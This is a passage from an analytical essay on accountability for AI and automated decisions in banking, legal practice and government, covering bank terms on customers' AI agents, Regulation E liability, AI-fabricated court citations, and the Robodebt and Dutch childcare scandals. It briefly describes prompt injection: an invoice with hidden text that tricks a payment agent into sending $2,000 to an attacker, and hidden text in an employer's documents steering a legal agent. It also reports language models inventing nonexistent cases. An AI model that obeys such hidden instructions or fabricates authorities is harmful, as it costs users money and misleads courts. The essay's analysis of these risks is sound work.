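Knight had its own duty to control its trading, and its controls were inadequate, so the SEC did not have to decide whether the technician was careless.

### Limits before the trade

That duty came from the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let their customers do so. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must block it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose software it is checking.

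The rule also requires the broker's chief executive, or an equivalent officer, to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in 2012, but the SEC found it defective because it lacked a statement that the controls met the rule's requirements.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, which might have saved the firm if it had been connected to the router. A spending rule that exists only in an AI agent's prompt has the same weakness.

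Much of this approach suits AI agents. A bank can enforce limits outside the model, and those limits work equally well however many payments the agent makes. The annual certification also scales, because the executive vouches for the controls rather than every trade, and she has a personal reason to ask whether those controls work.

Limits are less useful when a bad transaction looks like a good one. Software can compare the price of a share order with the market, but a £900 payment to the wrong plumber looks the same as one to the right plumber. Like the hotel's spending cap, the rule keeps mistakes small enough to survive but does little to improve an agent's judgement.

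Mistakes in lending and payments are also harder to correct than trading mistakes. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, at a loss, but a fraudster can move a payment abroad within minutes. Knight's error also hurt mainly Knight, and the risk of such losses gives any trading firm a strong reason to invest in controls. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customers lose money and the bank saves it, so the bank needs more outside pressure to invest in controls than a trading firm does.

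### The Senior Managers regime

British regulators can also hold individuals accountable. After the 2008 financial crisis, they struggled to penalise senior bankers because responsibility for bad decisions was spread across committees. Parliament responded to this problem of many hands with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they must prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

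In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Another company was in charge of getting the software ready, and they fined Abarca for not doing enough to check that company's assurances.

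A manager responsible for a lending agent would similarly need to show who tested the agent, what limits she set, which reports she received and what she did when the error rate rose. Holding her accountable is much fairer than blaming a reviewer who has two seconds for each decision, because the manager can hire more reviewers or switch the agent off.

The regime still leaves an accountability gap when everyone has been careful. A manager who took reasonable steps has committed no misconduct, even if the bank broke a rule. But she still has to explain what she did, so a regulator always has somebody to question.

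The harder problem is deciding which steps are reasonable when an agent can plan its own work and its supplier can change the model. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI, including more autonomous systems, could change retail finance and what that would mean for regulation. That month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems in their area.

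Such guidance would help a cautious manager who does not know how much testing is enough, but it would help less if it became a list of documents to collect. A manager could have a test report and a signed risk assessment on file and still not know that the agent is refusing loans to people who write in poor English.

### Model risk guidance

American regulators have relied more on guidance about the models themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued a letter known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Under this guidance, a bank should test a model before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep a list of all its models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which people who understand the model but did not build it look for its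 weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed.

An AI agent fits this definition badly because it makes payments or closes cases, whereas an ordinary model produces a number. The banking agencies replaced the letter in April 2026 but left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance, saying that they are new and changing quickly. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, describes this as part of a pattern of federal banking agencies excluding agentic AI from their guidance throughout the year. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

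Suppose a bank uses a conventional statistical model to score loan applicants and an AI agent to read the scores and pay out the loans. Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, even though the agent makes the payments. The bank must still operate safely, and an examiner can still object to an unsafe agent. But examiners have no agreed standard for judging agents, so the bank does not know what they will expect. Until the agencies write one, a sensible bank would apply effective challenge to its agents anyway.

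### Banks restrict their customers' agents

All these rules assume that the institution chose the software. In 2026 banks also had to deal with agents their customers had chosen. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September, and other companies were releasing tools that manage people's money. An agent with a customer's username and password can log in to her account and move her savings.

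*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes restrictions that three of the largest US banks announced in October. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers could give certain services permission to read their account information. Bank of America limited agents' access until it had worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. JPMorgan Chase said it would keep outside agents out of its systems while it built its own tools. Large banks were also detecting and removing agents already operating in customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

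Banks cannot reliably block agents that use a customer's own login, so in November several changed their terms to deal with the ones that got through.

| Bank | Effective | Main terms on outside AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer, and can block the agent without notice |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | The bank may treat the agent's requests as coming directly from the customer, and may block some tools |
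| Truist | 14 January 2027 | Customers may use only approved connection methods, and the bank has approved none for AI agents. It may treat an agent's instructions as authorised until the customer changes her login or tells the bank to stop |

Citi's terms are the most detailed. Its user agreement (Citi, 2026) warns customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, the bank will consider "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands her, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent followed her instructions, and makes her responsible for monitoring it.

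Citi's terms also say that if the agent leaks the customer's password, Citi will treat whatever anyone does with it as authorised by the customer. This would include anything done by a thief who got the password by hacking the agent's supplier.

The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything their representatives did, including transactions "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. But it defined a representative as a person, so it was unclear whether the terms covered software. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) extended customers' responsibility to outside AI tools, and to what people with access to their accounts do through the bank's own AI tools.

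Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* is more moderate. It lets the bank treat an agent's instructions as authorised, subject to applicable law, until the customer withdraws her permission. The idea of an approved connection could also become useful if Truist approves one.

### Security or competition

The banks have good reasons for caution. A customer who gives an agent her password lets it do everything she can do online, when she may only want it to pay the electricity bill. JPMorgan Chase warned of thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved. In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of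 scams, fraud*).

Banks could also lose a lot of money if AI agents move customers' deposits. According to Albu, the average American current account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. At 3.3%, a customer with $10,000 would earn $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

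Critics can therefore argue that the restrictions protect banks' low-interest deposits as well as their customers. Citi's new terms do not apply to agents that Citi provides, and JPMorgan Chase is building its own tools. A bank's own agent might be safer, because the bank can test it and limit what it does, but it seems unlikely to recommend a rival's savings account.

The economist's argument also points to a risk, because banks use these deposits to fund lending. If agents moved the money all at once, borrowers might pay more for loans, and some banks could run short of cash. That would be a stronger reason for regulators to manage the change than for each bank to decide which agents its customers may use.

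The kinds of transfer a bank blocks could help regulators judge its motives. Moving money to a customer's own savings account at another bank is less risky than paying a stranger, though a thief could open an account in the customer's name. The first bank also loses the deposit. If it could securely limit agents to transfers between a customer's own accounts and still refused to allow them, the security argument would look much weaker.

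### A $2,000 payment under Regulation E

The new terms cannot settle every dispute, because federal law protects consumers from unauthorised transfers. Under Regulation E, a consumer whose card or login has been stolen normally loses no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, or more if she still hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer 60 days after it appears on a statement.

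Suppose Maria gives an AI agent her bank login and asks it to pay $2,000 in rent to her landlord, J. Ortega. The agent pays a different J. Ortega, who spends the money and disappears.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The official interpretation applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. If Maria gives her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $2,000, she bears the loss.

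Maria might reply that the exception covers only a person, and her agent is software. This argument probably fails because the main definition also requires a person to have initiated the transfer. For her to win, a court would have to treat the agent as a person in the definition but not in the exception.

The bank has two simpler arguments. It can argue that the agent is Maria's tool, so she made the transfer herself, just as if she had typed the wrong account number. Or it can argue that the company running the agent made the transfer, using the login she gave it. Either way, she bears the $2,000 loss. She could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but its terms may exclude such losses.

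If Maria had told the bank on Monday that the agent no longer had her permission, and the agent had sent the money on Tuesday, the exception would no longer apply. The bank would probably have to refund her.

Maria's position is also stronger if someone else made the transfer. A thief might steal her login from the agent's supplier and use it to pay himself. He is a person, he had no authority, and Maria did not give him the login. Sharing it with the supplier may have been unwise, but under the official interpretation, carelessness does not increase a consumer's liability. Citi's sentence on leaked passwords suggests otherwise, and it lacks the exception for applicable law that Citi included for agents' mistakes. But consumers cannot sign away their rights under the federal statute behind Regulation E, so a court would probably refuse to apply Citi's sentence in a case like this.

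The hardest case is an agent that has been tricked. Suppose an attacker emails Maria a false invoice with hidden text telling the agent to send him $2,000. He never sees her login. If the agent counts as having made the transfer, the exception applies, just as it would if he had deceived her brother. If the attacker counts as having made it, using the agent as he might use her hacked laptop, the transfer is unauthorised. The second reading seems better when he controlled exactly what the agent did, but the regulation's wording supports either.

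| What happened | Is the transfer unauthorised? | Maria's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong payee | Probably not | $2,000 |
| The agent paid after she had told the bank to stop | Yes | Probably nothing |
| A thief stole her login from the agent's supplier | Probably | Up to $50 if she reports it promptly |
| An attacker tricked the agent with hidden text | Unsettled | Up to $50, or the full $2,000 |

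No court or regulator appears to have tested how the rule on furnished access applies to AI agents. The South Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, notes that the official interpretation mentions only people, such as relatives and colleagues. 송 also reports that two more banks, PNC and Citizens, adopted policies like Citi's in November.

The federal statute makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and Regulation E requires it to investigate when a consumer reports an error in time. Citi cannot avoid that duty by disclaiming any obligation to investigate what an agent did. But a customer who reads the terms may believe that she has no claim and never report the loss. Small businesses are in a worse position because Citi's agreement also covers some business customers, but Regulation E protects only consumers.

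### How regulators have responded

Regulators at first seemed to side with the banks. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the October restrictions but also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

The November terms were less well received. On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. California had given some warning in August, when Rohit Chopra announced that his agency would investigate how businesses use AI, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Chopra runs the agency that houses the state's financial regulator and once led the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.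 His concerns included whether AI was undermining long-standing consumer protections.

Kaitlin Asrow, who heads New York's financial regulator, described the risks of letting AI agents make transactions as unresolved, according to a commentary from EACCNY, a business association. She did not propose a particular solution.

Financial services lawyers expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, but a clear ruling may take years. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement, for example, sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions. An arbitrator could give Maria her money back without setting a precedent, and few people would hire a lawyer over $2,000. A state investigation may therefore produce an answer sooner than a customer's claim.

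A better way to connect agents to accounts would prevent some of these disputes. Bankers at a November conference discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). With only a password to go on, the bank cannot tell whether Maria or her agent made the mistake. If she had given the agent a signed mandate naming her landlord's account and the amount, the bank could have compared the payment with it and stopped the transfer. It would then be reasonable for Maria to bear the loss if she had entered the wrong account in the mandate, and for the bank to bear it if it had ignored the mandate.

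## Legal practice: lawyers and courts

Lawyers have less room than banks and their customers to argue about who is responsible, because a named lawyer normally takes responsibility for each document put before a court. A solicitor who signs a claim is responsible for all of it, whoever wrote the first draft. She owes her client competent work and confidentiality. She also owes the court a duty not to mislead it or make arguments without a proper basis, even if her client wants her to.

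If a lawyer fails in her duties, her client can sue her and her regulator can investigate; a tribunal may then strike her off. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, lists the court's own powers over a lawyer who presents false material. The court can criticise her publicly, make her pay costs, strike out the case, refer her to her regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings. Few bank employees answer to so many forums, or to forums that know their work so well.

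In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases involving invented authorities. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Dame Victoria Sharp referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. She also warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that courts would in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

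### Cases that no court decided

A language model can generate a convincing reference to a case that never happened. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about such fabricated material. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. Many decisions contain only a warning or an order to explain. Of the 587 decisions involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, for which the median is $3,000.

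A lawyer's conduct after someone spots the error can matter a great deal. The first three examples below come from Vaquill, and the last comes from Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

| Decision | What happened after the error came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (federal court in Oregon, December 2025) | Counsel deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up | $110,204 after a further order in March 2026, the largest sum in any American lawyer's case in the database |
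| *Fletcher v. Experian* (federal appeals court, February 2026) | Counsel was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (federal appeals court, June 2026) | The lawyers filed a correction without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from practice in that court |
| A Cleveland lawyer (Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026) | She sent a federal court 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases it had asked for | $7,500 from the federal court, then indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

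The Cleveland lawyer agreed to pay her penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing. Suspension at least protects new clients from a lawyer who ignores fines.

Candour can help even a lawyer who broke the rules. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in breach over a Delaware brief. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two.

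Clients can suffer as well. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false citations, and later ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client who loses a case this way may be able to sue the lawyer, but will recover little if the lawyer has no money or insurance.

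### Whether penalties have reduced the errors

Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 on 8 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Courts issued fewer than two such decisions a day on average during 2025, while the database grew by about five a day both from late December to May and from May to October.

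The pace seems to have risen sharply and then levelled off. Penalties may have contributed to the levelling off, but we cannot tell from the count, because courts often rule months after a filing and nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without mishap. If twice as many filings relied on AI by October as in May, a steady count would mean that the error rate had halved. Decisions involving American lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

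Fines of this size are a weak deterrent. Suppose a lawyer files 20 briefs a year and needs three hours to check the authorities in each. At $300 an hour, checking costs her $18,000 a year in time, six times the median penalty. Suspension is a much greater threat. But most of these lawyers probably trusted text that looked right without ever weighing the costs.

An automatic check might therefore do more than a larger fine. A court's filing system could look up every citation and return any document with a case it cannot find. Like the hotel's spending cap, this would work no matter how careless the user was. It would not catch briefs that misdescribe real cases, which also appear often in the database.

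### The duty to supervise

American lawyers already had to supervise junior lawyers, assistants and outside suppliers. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association explained how these duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. According to Vaquill, the opinion requires lawyers who manage firms to set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

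That is sensible but leaves much to judgement. A lawyer who asks an AI tool for a clearer heading needs to check very little, but one who asks it for authorities should open every case. She may be tempted to check less if the tool comes from a legal publisher. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may well do better. But in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, and the appeals court warned that the risk of hallucination remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

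Supervising software also differs from supervising a trainee because a model may invent a case when it cannot find a real one, while a trainee will usually admit to finding nothing.

Courts have begun to add their own rules. According to UNC Law Library, one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The court in *Lnu* imposed a certification requirement on the lawyers' firm for two years. The court in *Fletcher* had earlier considered such a requirement for every lawyer but decided against it.

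In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) extended its guidance on supervision to AI in June 2026. It had received 42 reports of possible misuse in a year, according to New Law Journal. In August it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Cox's *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (2026) reports that the notice followed mistakes at large firms, including Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell. Size and money evidently do not prevent these errors. According to Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), firms can expect closer scrutiny of whether they can show that they controlled the systems behind their services.

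### Naming the lawyer or the software

Federal court rules in northern Texas require lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page. One judge in Pennsylvania also wants lawyers to identify the tool and the passages it produced.

The Civil Justice Council's interim report proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claims), as long as a named lawyer took responsibility. AI is becoming part of so many legal tools that lawyers may soon struggle to say where they used it, and declarations could lead to more questions and delay.

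The final report, published in October 2026, kept to this position. It made 15 recommendations and rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or identify their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. This seems the better rule for legal argument, because a judge can test an argument without knowing who or what drafted it, and a lawyer careless enough to file invented cases could also falsely declare that she had checked them.

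A lawyer's signature cannot make up for AI changes to evidence, because the value of evidence depends on where it came from. If a witness remembers "a dark car" and an AI system changes this to "a black saloon", the court has lost the witness's own account. The council therefore wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The committee that writes the court rules has yet to act on these proposals.

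These measures do little about people who represent themselves. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but they have no licence to lose, and a chatbot may be the only legal help they can get. The council has called for urgent work on guidance for them. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired its working group, has also suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with AI-drafted claims (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*).

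### When an agent does the whole job

A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, but checking an agent that runs a case is much harder. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, Joel Hron (2026) argues that AI systems are taking over the execution of legal work while lawyers remain responsible for it. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and the remedies he proposes, such as durable logs and traceable sources, are features a supplier can sell.

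His argument still has some force. A solicitor's AI agent might research a claim for unfair dismissal, draft it, file it through her login and negotiate with the employer by email.

- Research. She can check the cases in the draft, but not a helpful case that the agent never found.
- Drafting. The employer's documents might contain hidden text that influences the agent, a risk the Civil Justice Council also describes.
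- Filing. If the agent files before she has read the claim, her name vouches for a document that nobody at the firm has seen.
- Negotiation. Her client will accept £20,000. The agent settles for £20,500 within an hour, although the employer would have paid £30,000. It stayed within its permission, and she may never find out what it gave away.

The lawyer is still accountable for all of this work, although she did almost none of it. Hron concedes this in his first sentence, so his title is wrong. But she may have little to say when her client asks why the case settled so low. She can avoid much of this problem by filing the claim and agreeing the final figure herself.

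The citation cases support his argument less than they seem to, because those lawyers could easily have checked the citations. He also says little about what suppliers should answer for, though it suits them to leave responsibility with the lawyer. In April 2026 a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,001 over a filing for which Charlotin's database lists CoCounsel as the tool. The court could discipline the lawyer, but CoCounsel's supplier, Thomson Reuters, was not a party to the case.

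### The risk of not using AI

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, a lawyer who refuses to use AI out of caution may be negligent if a competent lawyer would have used it.

In a dispute involving 200,000 emails, a law firm that searches by keyword could miss the message in which a director admits the fault, because he wrote "our little problem" instead of naming the product. If most competent firms would have used AI to read every email, the client may have a claim against the firm.

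A lawyer can in principle satisfy both demands by using AI and checking its work, but she cannot check all of it. Reading the emails at a minute each would take more than 3,300 hours. She can instead read everything the system marks as important and a random sample of what it rejects, which would give her a reasonable answer if a judge asked how she knew the search was adequate. English courts have allowed software to help sort documents in large cases since 2016, so they are already familiar with lawyers answering for a method rather than for each document.

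### Law firms built around AI

In 2025 Garfield.Law became the first purely AI-based firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised in England and Wales. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* explains the process. A plumber, for example, uploads an unpaid invoice. The system checks whether he has a claim and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a letter. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can prepare the claim and the documents for trial.

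The firm combines the three principles. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the most notorious source of errors. The client must approve every step. Philip Young, a solicitor and co-founder, began by checking every document himself and planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in the results.

Client approval is a limited safeguard. The plumber knows whether his customer paid, but he probably can't tell whether the letter misstates the law. The letter's legal accuracy depends on the system's design and the firm's checks, and the prices leave little money for checking. Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, two minutes would use up the £2 fee.

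Named solicitors are nevertheless responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. As with a bank's senior managers, this is fair if they can change the system or switch it off. The firm must also carry insurance, so a client with a good claim should be able to recover money.

The debtor has not hired Garfield and may get a demand for a bill she has already paid. Garfield states in its letters that they come from an AI system, and she can defend any claim in court. Small debts suit this approach partly because a judge can hear the dispute if the system makes a mistake. Immigration advice would be riskier because a client who misses a deadline might lose the right to stay in the country.

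Other firms are already moving into such areas. Lawfairy, a technology-only firm, completed its first consumer case by securing a UK visa for a Swiss national, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026). Conclusive Legal, which describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", launched a fixed-price litigation service in November 2026, according to *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026).

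### When the judge uses AI

A court can hold lawyers accountable only if it does its own job properly, and invented authorities have begun to appear in rulings too. Charlotin's database records that in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court sent a case back after finding invented authorities that involved both a prosecutor and the trial judge. India's Supreme Court was also examining a tribunal's order after a lawyer alleged that most of the judgments it cited could not be verified.

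A judge in England answers for her decisions by giving reasons, usually in public, and a higher court can overturn what she decides. The losing party generally cannot sue her for getting a case wrong, and the government cannot dismiss her for it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the reasons are her own.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. AI must not determine outcomes or displace a judge's assessment of the evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges must verify any AI-generated material they use and remain fully accountable for it.

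Those are sound rules, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether judges follow them. A judge who reads an AI system's draft before forming a view may adopt its reasoning without noticing. An appeal would probably expose a fake case, because anyone can check whether it exists. A distorted summary of the evidence is more likely to survive, since appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because she heard the witnesses. That deference makes much less sense if she relied on an AI system's summary. If courts told the parties which parts of a judgment AI had helped with, the parties would have a chance to challenge it.

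Arbitration has weaker safeguards. Hearings are usually private, and courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award and signs it. Two building companies might reasonably accept this to settle a small dispute quickly, but a homeowner who agreed to it in a builder's standard terms has given much weaker consent.

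If the association removed the human arbitrator, the losing party could still get reasons, but a model can write plausible reasons for either result. A company that often appeared before the system might also test different versions of its argument on the same model and submit the one that won most often. The association would have to account for the AI arbitrator in ways that aren't possible with a human one, for example by letting outsiders test whether it decides the same dispute the same way twice. The losing party would still need a person who could hear an appeal.

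## Government decisions made by AI

A building company that distrusts an AI arbitrator can leave it out of its next contract. A woman who claims a carer's benefit cannot take her claim to another government. Because she can't go elsewhere, public law gives her protections that a bank's customer has only in part:

- Legal authority. A bank can turn her down for almost any reason that is not discriminatory, but a benefits agency can refuse her only on grounds that a law provides.
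- Reasons. She can often require the agency to explain its decision.
- Appeal. A tribunal or court can overturn the decision.
- A legislature. A minister must answer in parliament for what the agency does.

The duty to give reasons lets people use their other protections. For many federal decisions, Australians who are affected can demand a written statement of the facts found, the evidence and the reasoning. A carer who is told only "You do not meet the criteria" doesn't know what to dispute. If she is told "Your form of 3 May shows 28 hours of care a week, and the Act requires 35", she can point out that the form lists 38.

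In Australia and the Netherlands, all four protections failed for years, and the software involved was far simpler than an AI agent.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people it had overpaid. The software compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

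Suppose a shop assistant earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people. The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of these people, according to The New Daily (2023).

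Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention their advice. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the department while it was preparing that proposal (NACC, 2026). It found that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

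Cabinet and the Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme, but both were working from false information. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals did repeatedly rule against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, and Carney explains that the government avoided publicity by not appealing the cases it lost. The people who won had their debts corrected, while the software kept producing the same error for everyone else.

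Carney calculates that only about one false debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 in total, reached the tribunal. At its height, the scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, which is more than 400 per working hour.

Australia's Robodebt scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's banking regulator, APRA. The government kept the scheme for three more years, until Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court and won.

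In 2023 a royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

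Taxpayers bore most of the financial consequences. Robodebt was meant to save money but cost the government A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for victims. In September, 11 years after the scheme began, parliament was still passing legislation about those payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

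The people who ran Robodebt have suffered much less. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which cleared four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister (AAP, *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*). The NACC found that the other two, Withnell and Wilson, had acted corruptly, but did not refer them for prosecution. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes this as the trade-off for compelling people to answer. In Bovens's terms, the public eventually got a full account, but very few consequences followed.

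### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parent who received €15,000 but could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full amount.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, the model did not show them why a score was high. They therefore began each review with an unexplained reason to suspect the parent.

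Again, people inside the institution knew about the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families and also recommended compensation. He could publish his findings but could not force anyone to pay.

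The courts could have forced the authority to change, and in this respect the Dutch failure was worse than the Australian one. For years, until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted that the law required full repayment. Parents who appealed were therefore heard by independent judges but still told to pay.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The report blamed ministers, officials, the courts, and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, but he won the next election and remained prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, so the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. The state has since recognised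 more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### How far autonomy was to blame

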